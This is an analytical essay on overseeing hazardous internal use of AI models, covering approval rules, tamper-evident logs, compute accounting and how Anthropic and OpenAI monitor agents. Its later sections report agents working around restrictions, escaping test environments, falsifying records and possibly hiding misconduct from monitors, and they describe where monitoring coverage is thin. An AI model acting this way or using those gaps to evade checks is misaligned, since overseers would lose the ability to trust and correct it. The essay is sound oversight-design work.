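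American biologists have long needed permission for some dangerous work. Committees at universities and research institutes review experiments, and the federal government separately controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens.

An institution that receives National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for recombinant DNA work must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee has at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Members can't vote on projects they work on. The committee can demand stricter containment or refuse approval, and the riskiest experiments also need permission from the NIH. An AI company could copy much of this, including the outside members.

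To work with select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and Ebola, a US laboratory must register with the government, name everyone who will have access, and have plans for security, biosafety and incident response. The FBI checks each person, and the approval lasts at most three years. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate federal permission. A vetted scientist therefore still needs permission for some experiments, and the same should hold for a vetted AI researcher.

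Both systems have failed. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, mailed the spores that killed five people in 2001. Congress introduced the individual checks after the attacks, yet Ivins kept his access for several more years. In 2015 the Defense Department found that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade in samples it believed were dead. The strict rules did not cover dead samples, and the laboratory's tests had not reliably shown that the spores were dead. AI developers who rely on an untested sandbox face much the same problem.

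Another failure came from unclear rules about who had to be consulted. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the coronavirus. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But an official at the federal institute that had funded the group's tools said the institute would have wanted to discuss the experiments beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need to tell the institute.

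In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on such research that covered more pathogens than the previous one and made researchers responsible for identifying risky projects and referring them for review. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and, until then, to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible.

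The 2024 policy's coverage depended on federal funding, so it would not have covered most of what a private AI company does. The select agent rules are a better model in this respect because they also apply to private laboratories.

### Three answers to the researcher

Approvers should usually grant the request if the library is on an isolated machine. Two people approve it, the researcher gets two weeks, and the company decides separately how to tell the library's maintainers about any flaws. The worst likely outcome is that attack code leaks before the maintainers can fix the flaws. Isolation and restricted storage make that less likely.

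Suppose the researcher wants to test the flaw on a bank's live website. The AI company can't approve this alone, because the bank owns the system, and breaking in without its consent is generally a crime. If the bank agrees, the request should list the exact machines and the hours of the test, and someone with the power to stop the test should watch it. The model will also need a network connection, so the company loses the protection that made the first job easy to approve. It makes sense to start with a copy of the site and move to the live one only if the researcher can't answer the question using the copy.

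Approving a biological request requires a biologist from outside the team, because a security lead can't judge which answers would be dangerous. For example, a researcher might want to measure whether the helpful-only model could guide someone through making a pathogen more transmissible. The written answer may itself be hazardous. Maintainers can fix a software flaw, which makes the attack much less useful, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer. The approver should therefore ask whether harmless organisms or partial questions would measure the ability well enough, and refuse a request for a complete protocol if they would.

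If the model can also operate laboratory equipment, the AI company's approval isn't enough. The laboratory's biosafety committee has to review the experiment if the NIH rules apply, and work with a listed pathogen also needs the federal permissions.

### Where approval breaks

Vague categories cause problems even when everyone is honest. "Security research" covers work on both the offline library and the bank's website. A company can also change its own categories. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but don't meet the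 new threshold. The change may have made the threshold more precise, but it shows that an approval rule is weaker when the company can change the definition it depends on. Concrete triggers, such as a disabled filter, are harder to redefine.

Approval can become routine, which is hard to notice because the paperwork still looks complete. An approver who has seen 50 harmless requests will probably skim the next one. Anthropic found a similar problem in the human review of its training environments. Automated monitors had flagged some environments as flawed, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. To test its approval process, it could also occasionally submit a fake request that should be refused and check whether anyone refuses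 it.

Blanket permissions can do more damage because a single decision covers many later uses. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use switched off the company's biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. The setting also stopped flagged exchanges from being recorded or sent for review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a model, had staff read the most worrying ones, and found no clear misuse. An expiry date might have exposed the mistake within weeks, because someone would have had to renew the permission and say whom it covered.

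Employees can also skip the procedure by accident, because they have to remember to follow it until software enforces it. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still building controls to stop its staff from unintentionally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules required.

Agents pose a newer problem because they can start further tasks. While examining the library, the researcher's agent might find that a flaw depends on a second piece of software and launch another agent to test it. That agent might look for a live server running the software. Each step follows from the one before, but nobody has approved that server as a target. A sensible rule would allow an agent to pass on only the permissions it already has and require a new request from a person for each new target. Stix and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems their own access rights, as employees have.

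Software has to enforce these limits. At Anthropic, a monitor screens all the actions of agents on the company's main platform before they run, according to Mint. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Those figures don't measure how many harmful actions it let through. The monitor is also less effective when the limits are vague. If the researcher's approval covers "open-source security", an agent that looks for a live server may not be breaking any rule.

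## What the log records and how it is protected from alteration

Suppose the security researcher gets approval and the model finds a working attack on the open-source library. Six months later, criminals use the same flaw to break into a hospital. Investigators will want to know who saw the attack code, where it went and whether the researcher stayed within the approval. The company can answer only if it recorded those things at the time and can show that nobody has changed the record since.

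### What an entry should contain

Ordinary computer security already has lists of what to record. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the American standards agency, specifies that logs should record the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops standards for the internet, has a draft for AI agents by engineers from companies including OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. The draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), would also require logs to record the person or system the agent acts for, the tool it used, the permission decision and an identifier that links related events.

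A log of hazardous use needs to record the model version and which safeguards were missing, but neither list includes them. Two versions of a model can differ greatly in capability, and investigators may have to rerun the exact version to understand what happened. They also need to know which safeguards were missing to identify the requests the model would normally have refused.

The entry also has to be traceable to a person. If the researcher's agent launches a second agent, the second agent's entry should name both the first agent and the researcher. An approval number links the session to the limits the approvers set. The stated purpose should be copied automatically from the approved request, so that nobody can write a more convenient one later.

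Prompts and outputs are the most revealing part of the entry and the most dangerous to keep. The entry also needs the details of the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands it ran and the programs it used. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a later version of the IETF draft requires a record of each action but not of details such as an email's recipient. For the library job, "scanned a server" is of little use without the server's address. A list of the systems the agent touched makes it easy to see whether it left its isolated machine, and the computing time helps others look for missing entries.

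The library job might leave this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,182,007; 14 October, 09:12 to 11:47 |
| Who did the work | Agent 2, launched by agent 1, launched by researcher R-114 |
| Model | Helpful-only version, build 31 |
| Safeguards off | Refusal training, cyber filter |
| Approval | AP-2291, expires 23 October |
| Stated purpose | Find flaws in a copy of version 4.2 of the library, on an isolated machine |
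| Prompts and outputs | In the encrypted store; hash 9c41… |
| Tool calls | 312 commands with their details, in the encrypted store; hash e07b… |
| Systems touched | Test machine T-17; no network connections |
| Computing used | 8 accelerators for 2 hours 35 minutes, or 20.7 accelerator-hours |
| Result | One working attack, in restricted storage as item X-88 |

The company's software should fill in every line of the log during the session, because a researcher or AI agent writing the entry can leave things out.

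### Chaining the entries together

The hashes in the table work like fingerprints. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text or file, however long, into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

A hash chain uses this to tie each entry to the one before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of that entry is

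$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses this formula with SHA-256. The idea is much older. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), it began with Haber and Stornetta's method for time-stamping documents, and Schneier and Kelsey later adapted hashing to protect the entries a computer made before an attacker took it over.

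If an administrator edits entry 4,182,007 to remove a working attack, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of entry 4,182,008. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting the entry also breaks the chain and leaves a gap in the entry numbers.

But an administrator who controls the whole database can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. An ordinary computer can do this for millions of entries in under a minute, and the forged chain will pass every internal check. The only trace is a different final hash, which can be detected only by comparing it with a saved copy of the original.

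### Checking one entry among 10 million

A chain is also awkward for an outside assessor. To check the library entry against the last hash, the assessor needs the content of every later entry, most of which the assessor has no reason to see.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the formulas for a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Each entry gets its own hash, and each pair of hashes gets a joint one:

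$$\text{leaf} = H(0 \,\|\, e_i) \qquad \text{node} = H(1 \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The 0 and 1 bytes stop anyone from passing off a joint hash as an entry. The pairing continues until only one hash, called the root hash, remains.

With four entries, the leaves are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first two combine into $g$, the last two into $h$, and $g$ and $h$ into the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company gives the assessor that entry, $d$ and $g$. The assessor hashes the entry to get $c$, combines $c$ with $d$ to get $h$, and combines $g$ with $h$. If the result matches the root the assessor already holds, the entry is in the log and nobody has altered it. The assessor can do this check without seeing the other three entries.

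Proving that an entry is in the log takes one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree of 10 million entries has 24 levels, because 10 million is between $2^{23}$ (8,388,608) and $2^{24}$ (16,777,216). Each proof therefore contains about 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. The newest 1.6 million entries are on a smaller branch, so their proofs contain at most 22 hashes.

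A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of 10 million entries, this proof contains at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, according to the formula in Laurie et al.

Speed isn't an obstacle either. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree of this kind, designed for a log with an untrusted operator. It recorded more than 1,750 events a second in benchmarks. For comparison, Anthropic's agent monitor averaged about 375 decisions a second in August 2026.

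### Who keeps the root hash

An administrator who rewrites an old entry can rebuild the tree as easily as the chain. Someone else who holds the earlier root hash can detect the change, because the rebuilt tree will not match it. That person must be outside the control of the company's administrators and of the executives who can give them orders. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering but still requires others to trust the operator.

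A regulator or an outside auditor could receive the root hash and the number of entries every hour. A year of hourly hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes and reveals nothing about the sessions. The entry count shows roughly how busy the company is, so the recipient should keep it confidential. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead posts its hashes to a blockchain, which removes the need to choose a trusted recipient. That seems unnecessary for a regulated company, since the regulator can keep the hashes.

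Regular deposits also expose an executive's attempt to switch off the log, because a missing deposit alerts the outside body within the hour that something is wrong. Someone could still alter an entry without leaving evidence before the next deposit, so an hour between deposits may be too long for the most dangerous models.

Laurie and his co-authors warn that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log. A company could, for example, give its auditor a root hash for one set of entries and the regulator a root hash for another. The auditor and the regulator can catch this by comparing their hashes.

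### Uses that never reach the log

These cryptographic checks show that entries have not changed since someone deposited the root hash, but not that the entries were true when the software wrote them or that every use has an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software that runs an agent writes a false record. They gave one such program a hash chain and made it falsify its records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

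Records also lose content by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, which accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Zhao proves that no amount of signing lets someone who reads only the log certify that every use had approval. Suppose a researcher used the model twice in a month, both times with approval. If there had also been a third, unapproved session that nobody entered, the log would be identical. Outside copies of the root hash would be identical too, so they don't help. The log can still disprove the claim that every use had approval if it contains an unapproved session and the list of approvals is complete.

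Comparing the agent's record with a second record from a different source can reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of everything that passed between the agent software and the model, then checked the agent's record against it for omitted or invented entries. In a test on previously unseen records, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI examiners that had only the agent's record did much worse. In a separate test, two of them recognised 49% of the altered records. A third recognised 85%, but it also called 42% of the clean ones altered.

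None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software, so a developer would have to add one. The natural place is on the servers that run the model, because every prompt has to pass through them. A team other than the one that builds the agents should keep this record. It would reveal false reports by an agent or faults in a program, but an executive with authority over both teams could still have a session left out of both teams' records.

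### Comparing the log with metered computing

Running a model takes computing power even if nobody logs the session. Writers on arms-control-style agreements for AI use this fact in a check they call compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up the computing that an operator has declared and inspectors have verified, then comparing the sum with what the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a violation, the operator has shown that none took place. The same method works for checking whether one company's log leaves out sessions.

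Take an invented example. In one week, meters at a company's data centre record 50,000 accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. The log entries add up to 49,200:

$$50{,}000 - 49{,}200 = 800$$

The company has to account for the remaining 800 hours, or 1.6% of the total. Some will have innocent explanations, such as crashed jobs or hardware tests, and an assessor can ask for the maintenance records. But 800 hours is enough for 38 sessions like the one in the table, or for 8 chips to run continuously for more than four days. If the same unexplained amount appears every week, someone should find out which machines it comes from.

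The meter is only useful if the people who manage the log can't adjust the meter itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses meters built into the chips, which could count clock cycles. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also consider separate devices, such as power meters, which inspectors could add to existing data centres. They caution that much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

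The biggest gap in compute accounting is small uses. It can expose a secret training run or a large group of runaway agents, but not an employee who asks a helpful-only model for one piece of attack code. If the meters are accurate to within 1%, then 500 of the 50,000 hours are in doubt, and the entire library session falls within that margin of error.

Someone could also hide work by padding the log, for example by recording a 20-hour job as 40 hours and using the extra 20 hours for unlogged work. This is hard to spot because honest figures also vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that officially takes $10^{25}$ calculations but really takes $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, because the chips repeat some steps to save memory.

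An assessor can look for padding by rerunning a sample of logged sessions. Until recently, reruns gave only approximate matches, because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the set-up, and a developer could pass off a false record as a rounding difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that an auditor can reproduce a model's output exactly, including rounding errors, without slowing down the original run. The method can work without identical hardware. To allow this, the log would have to describe the software and hardware in more detail than the table above does.

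Electrical measurements can also help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia chip to detect training when the operator had declared only inference (running a finished model) or idle time. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the test used a small model on a single chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

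None of these checks reveals why someone used the model, because writing attack code and summarising a contract both count as inference. An entry with a false purpose and the right number of hours would still reconcile, and only a person or monitor reading the session could discover that the purpose was false.

### Copied weights and local set-ups

Logging at the servers works only if people have to use those servers. A researcher studying a model's internal workings may load its weights directly onto a research cluster and run it with a custom script, and that session goes unrecorded unless the cluster keeps its own log.

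A company can close much of this gap by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines with logging switched on. Each time a machine loaded the weights, it would then create a separate log entry, with an approval number if the model is hazardous. The company should also meter its research clusters, because otherwise the reconciliation covers only the machines where people already follow the rules.

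Once someone has copied the weights to a rented server or a private machine, neither the log nor the company's meters can record what happens next. Baker and colleagues treat hidden computing as a separate problem from checking known data centres. Their methods for finding it include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which are very different from an audit log. The log's last useful entry may be the record of the copying itself, which is a good reason to require two people to approve any copying.

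*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic in and out of a data centre. The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the work itself. The design focuses on traffic to outside customers, so a developer would have to adapt it to cover staff traffic.

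### Storing, reading and deleting the contents

In the table, only the basic record is stored in the tree, while the prompts, outputs and commands are in a separate encrypted store. *Agent Flight Recorder* likewise encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose a single event. The company could then show an assessor the library session without exposing the rest of the week's records.

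This arrangement also makes deletion possible. In *aiAuthZ*, the software can erase an entry's encrypted content without removing the entry, and it adds a new entry to record the erasure. The chain still passes verification because it depends on the content's hash, which remains. One precaution is to add a random number to the content before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out a short or predictable answer by hashing likely candidates until one matched. The same precaution applies when a company publishes hashes of software flaws it hasn't yet disclosed.

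The company might delete the library attack once the maintainers have fixed the flaw and most users have updated. It should delete instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous much sooner. However, deletion destroys evidence, and someone with something to hide could claim that a record was too dangerous to keep. NIST offers the option of requiring two people to approve any deletion of audit records. For a hazardous session, one of them should come from outside the team. For an executive's session, one should come from outside the company.

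Besides separation of duties, NIST's catalogue includes storing the records on a physically separate system and giving even privileged users read-only access. A developer could go further by showing reviewers only the basic record at first, requiring them to request the contents of a session, and logging each request. Agents should have no access to the system that stores the records.

A developer also has to decide what happens if logging fails. One of NIST's options is to shut the system down unless another way of logging is available. That is sensible for a helpful-only model, since the log is meant to cover every session, but it would be excessive for an assistant that drafts sales contracts.

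NIST leaves the retention period to each organisation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) surveyed AI companies about safeguards for widespread internal use, and one company selected the option of logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. Thirty days is enough for routine review but too short for problems that take longer to discover. For example, the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors lasted about a year. If the company had kept transcripts for only 30 days, its later search for misuse would have missed most of that period.

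A developer can keep the basic record for many years because it takes up little space. Ten million entries of one kilobyte each take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The contents are bulkier and more tempting to thieves, so a reasonable compromise is to keep them for a few months for ordinary work and at least two years for sessions with a hazardous capability. In the hospital case, investigators who arrived after six months would still find the attack code and could compare it with what the criminals used. If the developer deleted contents after 30 days, the investigators would find only the code's hash, which would match only if the criminals had used an identical file.

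## How logs are reviewed

Unlike investigators of the hospital break-in, who know which attack they are looking for, a company doing routine review has to find a few bad sessions of unknown kinds among a great many harmless ones. Software does nearly all of this review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At one developer, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a person.

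### From flag to closed case

Suppose the agent tries to connect to a server outside its isolated machine during the library job. A monitor scans the session and flags it. The developer deliberately tunes this monitor to flag too much rather than too little, since the later stages mostly receive only what it passes on.

A second automated system then does a longer review. It can read the whole session, the approval and the network records, and it may find a harmless explanation, such as a request for a routine software update. If it doesn't, it writes a summary for a person. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes much the same arrangement, in which a small team reads tens of sessions a week.

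The human reviewer can close the case, question the researcher, or escalate to someone outside the researcher's team who has the authority to stop the job and suspend the researcher's access. Whoever closes the case should record the reason in the log. Someone else should reread a sample of closed cases, because no one usually investigates further after a case is wrongly closed.

In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described a less formal procedure. Staff used the company's internal Slack to report strange behaviour, then considered how much effort to put into investigating it. They were less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. That makes sense for a model's quirks, but misuse by a person will usually be rare too. Anthropic had not evaluated how good these investigations were.

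*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes timing each part of the process: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. A company that published only the first of these times could appear to respond quickly even if its flags went unread for a week.

### Why most alerts are false

Take an invented month with 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are misuse. The monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions. It therefore produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

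$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{9}{1{,}009} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Reading every alert, at ten minutes each, would take about 168 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Improving the catch rate to 100% would add only one real alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help the reviewers far more, because it would leave only 109 alerts to read, including the same 9 real ones.

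Real monitors can flag more than this one does. The two that Anthropic described in April flagged 1% and 1.2% of the internal traffic they read, which is why the second automated look matters so much. Anthropic's second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags. When staff mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, it passed on four of them. Applying those rates to the invented month gives:

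| | Misuse | Innocent | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second look | about 7 | about 50 | 13% |

A person can read 57 alerts in under ten hours, but the company has lost about three of the ten real cases. That estimate rests on only five test transcripts, so the true loss could be much higher or lower. Anthropic also found that its monitor had flagged two incidents in which a model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a person through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

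### What a random sample can find

Reviewers who read only flagged sessions never learn what the monitor misses, so they should also read some sessions at random. If misuse makes up 0.1% of sessions, a sample of 3,000 will very probably include at least one case:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

In the invented month, however, misuse makes up only 10 sessions in a million, and the same sample will probably contain none:

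$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{3{,}000} \approx 3\%$$

Reaching 95% in that month would mean reading about 259,000 sessions, more than a quarter of the total. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises misuse in every session that contains it.

So reviewers who read a random sample will probably find a common problem, such as a team that routinely uses a helpful-only model without approval, but are unlikely to catch a lone insider. Their chances improve if they can narrow the search. If only 5,000 of the million sessions used a helpful-only model and all 10 cases were among them, reading about 1,300 of those sessions at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. This is another reason for the log to record which safeguards a session lacked.

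### Live alerts and later review

A live monitor acts while the agent is still working. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built one for its internal tests. The monitor is meant to detect agents that aggressively probe or try to escape the test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Live monitors have to classify actions quickly, often before their purpose is clear, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

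Later review can draw on the complete session, other records and newer models, though it can't undo a break-in. To find more cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged, which would take a person more than 17 years at one a minute without breaks. The search found the four incidents the company had already identified and nothing else as serious.

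In the library job, a live monitor should block a connection to an outside server, because the harm could be immediate. A reviewer can wait until the next morning to check whether the researcher asked for more attack code than the job needed.

### Misuse spread over many sessions

Some misuse is only visible across a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose steps could each look acceptable but led towards a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This helps when an agent strays from its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a user who gives harmful instructions.

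A careful insider would also spread the work across sessions that each have an ordinary explanation. The insider might find a flaw in a software library in one session, list the companies that use the library in another, and draft an email to one of their administrators in a third, a week later.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, says Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. In November it gave business customers access to a system that searches for such patterns. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi connects the system to an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which the attackers divided the tasks among several AI agents.

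If the log of internal use links sessions by person, approval and target, software can review a researcher's whole month of sessions together. This works only if the company hasn't already deleted the contents of those sessions.

### OpenAI's monitoring

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding agent traffic. The model reviewed everything each agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups. The monitoring found agents working around restrictions to finish their tasks, but no sabotage.

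The 99.9% applied only to coding traffic. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Even for agents' everyday work, coverage depends on which traffic the company counts. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

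OpenAI expanded the system in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The company expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false.

OpenAI described the next version on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* sets out its four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero:

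- **Layer 0** consists of probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity rather than in its text. They are cheap to run and raise many false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they pass to the next layer, in case the probes miss something.
- **Layer 1** is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
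- **Layer 2** is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that deserves research.
- **Layer 3** compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work, including training runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex.

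The 5% sample is a limited backup to the probes. If the probes missed all 10 misuse sessions in the invented month, the sample would include at least one about 40% of the time. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so the reviewer model checks them directly at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would cover agents that work for hours without finishing a turn.

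According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the October system covers all of OpenAI's own use of Codex. For GPT-6 Astra and any model that matches or exceeds it, the system also covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It covers most work by somewhat weaker models too. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

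High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the work. OpenAI tested the monitoring system on records of the Hugging Face break-in. In September, the monitors detected a real escape from a training environment.

Fast alerts depend on someone being on call. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training reach responders at any hour. The other alerts raise too many false alarms for that, so responders get them only during working hours, and alerts to responders are turned off for internal Codex traffic. That leaves a large gap in protection against insider misuse, because Codex is the tool employees use most. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

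### What Anthropic, Google and Meta report

Anthropic reads a different share of each kind of traffic. These are the rates it gave for most internal users in April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the August report repeated them.

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from the most common agent set-ups | All |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
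| Actions from the most common agent set-ups, together with their prompts | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Any traffic | 0.02% |

At the 25% rate, a monitor that samples each action independently has a 94% chance of reading at least one of 10 such actions. At 0.2%, it has only an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange, even in a session with 100 exchanges. ai.rud.is points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

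Anthropic's researchers receive about 50 sessions a week for manual review. Anthropic has published more about how well its monitors perform than OpenAI, whose October account included no detection rates. One Anthropic monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour in one test set, but it missed almost every attempt that used a METR tester's best strategy.

In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be the only companies that had published anything about how they review their internal agents' transcripts. Google and Meta may well monitor their agents without describing it. Google DeepMind conducts safety reviews of some large internal deployments, but these assess the model and do not involve reading what staff do with it. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that developers did not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity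 they monitor.

In all of these systems, monitors can miss misbehaviour or be misled by the models they watch. The monitor is often closely related to the agent, so it might also overlook the agent's misconduct on purpose. Anthropic tested for this and saw no sign of it, though it admitted that the tests were probably not very realistic. Training can also make misconduct harder to detect, because a model that earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide it instead of stopping. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, so a month with no detected failures is weak evidence that none occurred.

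### Checking use against the approved purpose

The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly look for agents that do something their users or the company did not want. An employee who gets attack code from a helpful-only model may not trigger them, because the model did as it was told. To catch unapproved use, a reviewer has to compare the session with what the employee was approved to do.

Software can do part of this review exactly, such as checking that the library job's model, machine, dates and computing time match approval AP-2291. OpenAI has built some of the software needed. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that gives each research job an identification number. Every research job that runs an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The servers that run the models check with Control Room whether a job may continue, and they stop producing output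 for it within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests.

A valid link proves only that an approval exists. The monitor must also judge whether the work fits the approved purpose, so it needs the text of the approval as well as its number. For example, if the approval covers work on an offline copy of a software library and the prompts mention a particular hospital's login page, the monitor should send the session to a human reviewer, even if the agent never connected to a network.

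### Staff privacy

Employees will accept log review more readily if reviewers see little of their ordinary work. Anthropic sells business customers a reporting tool whose privacy settings a developer could adapt for its own staff. Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las empresas que usan Claude ya pueden leer los* (2026) explains that the tool reads a sample of employees' conversations and summarises what they use Claude for. If the employer turns on the optional names feature, each session still appears under "User" until someone reveals the name, and the tool records each time this happens. Sessions about health, religion, immigration status and similar subjects count only towards totals. Anthropic warns customers not to use the reports to judge individual performance or make employment decisions, but managers could still do so. The website Futurism called the tool a way for bosses to spy on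 their employees.

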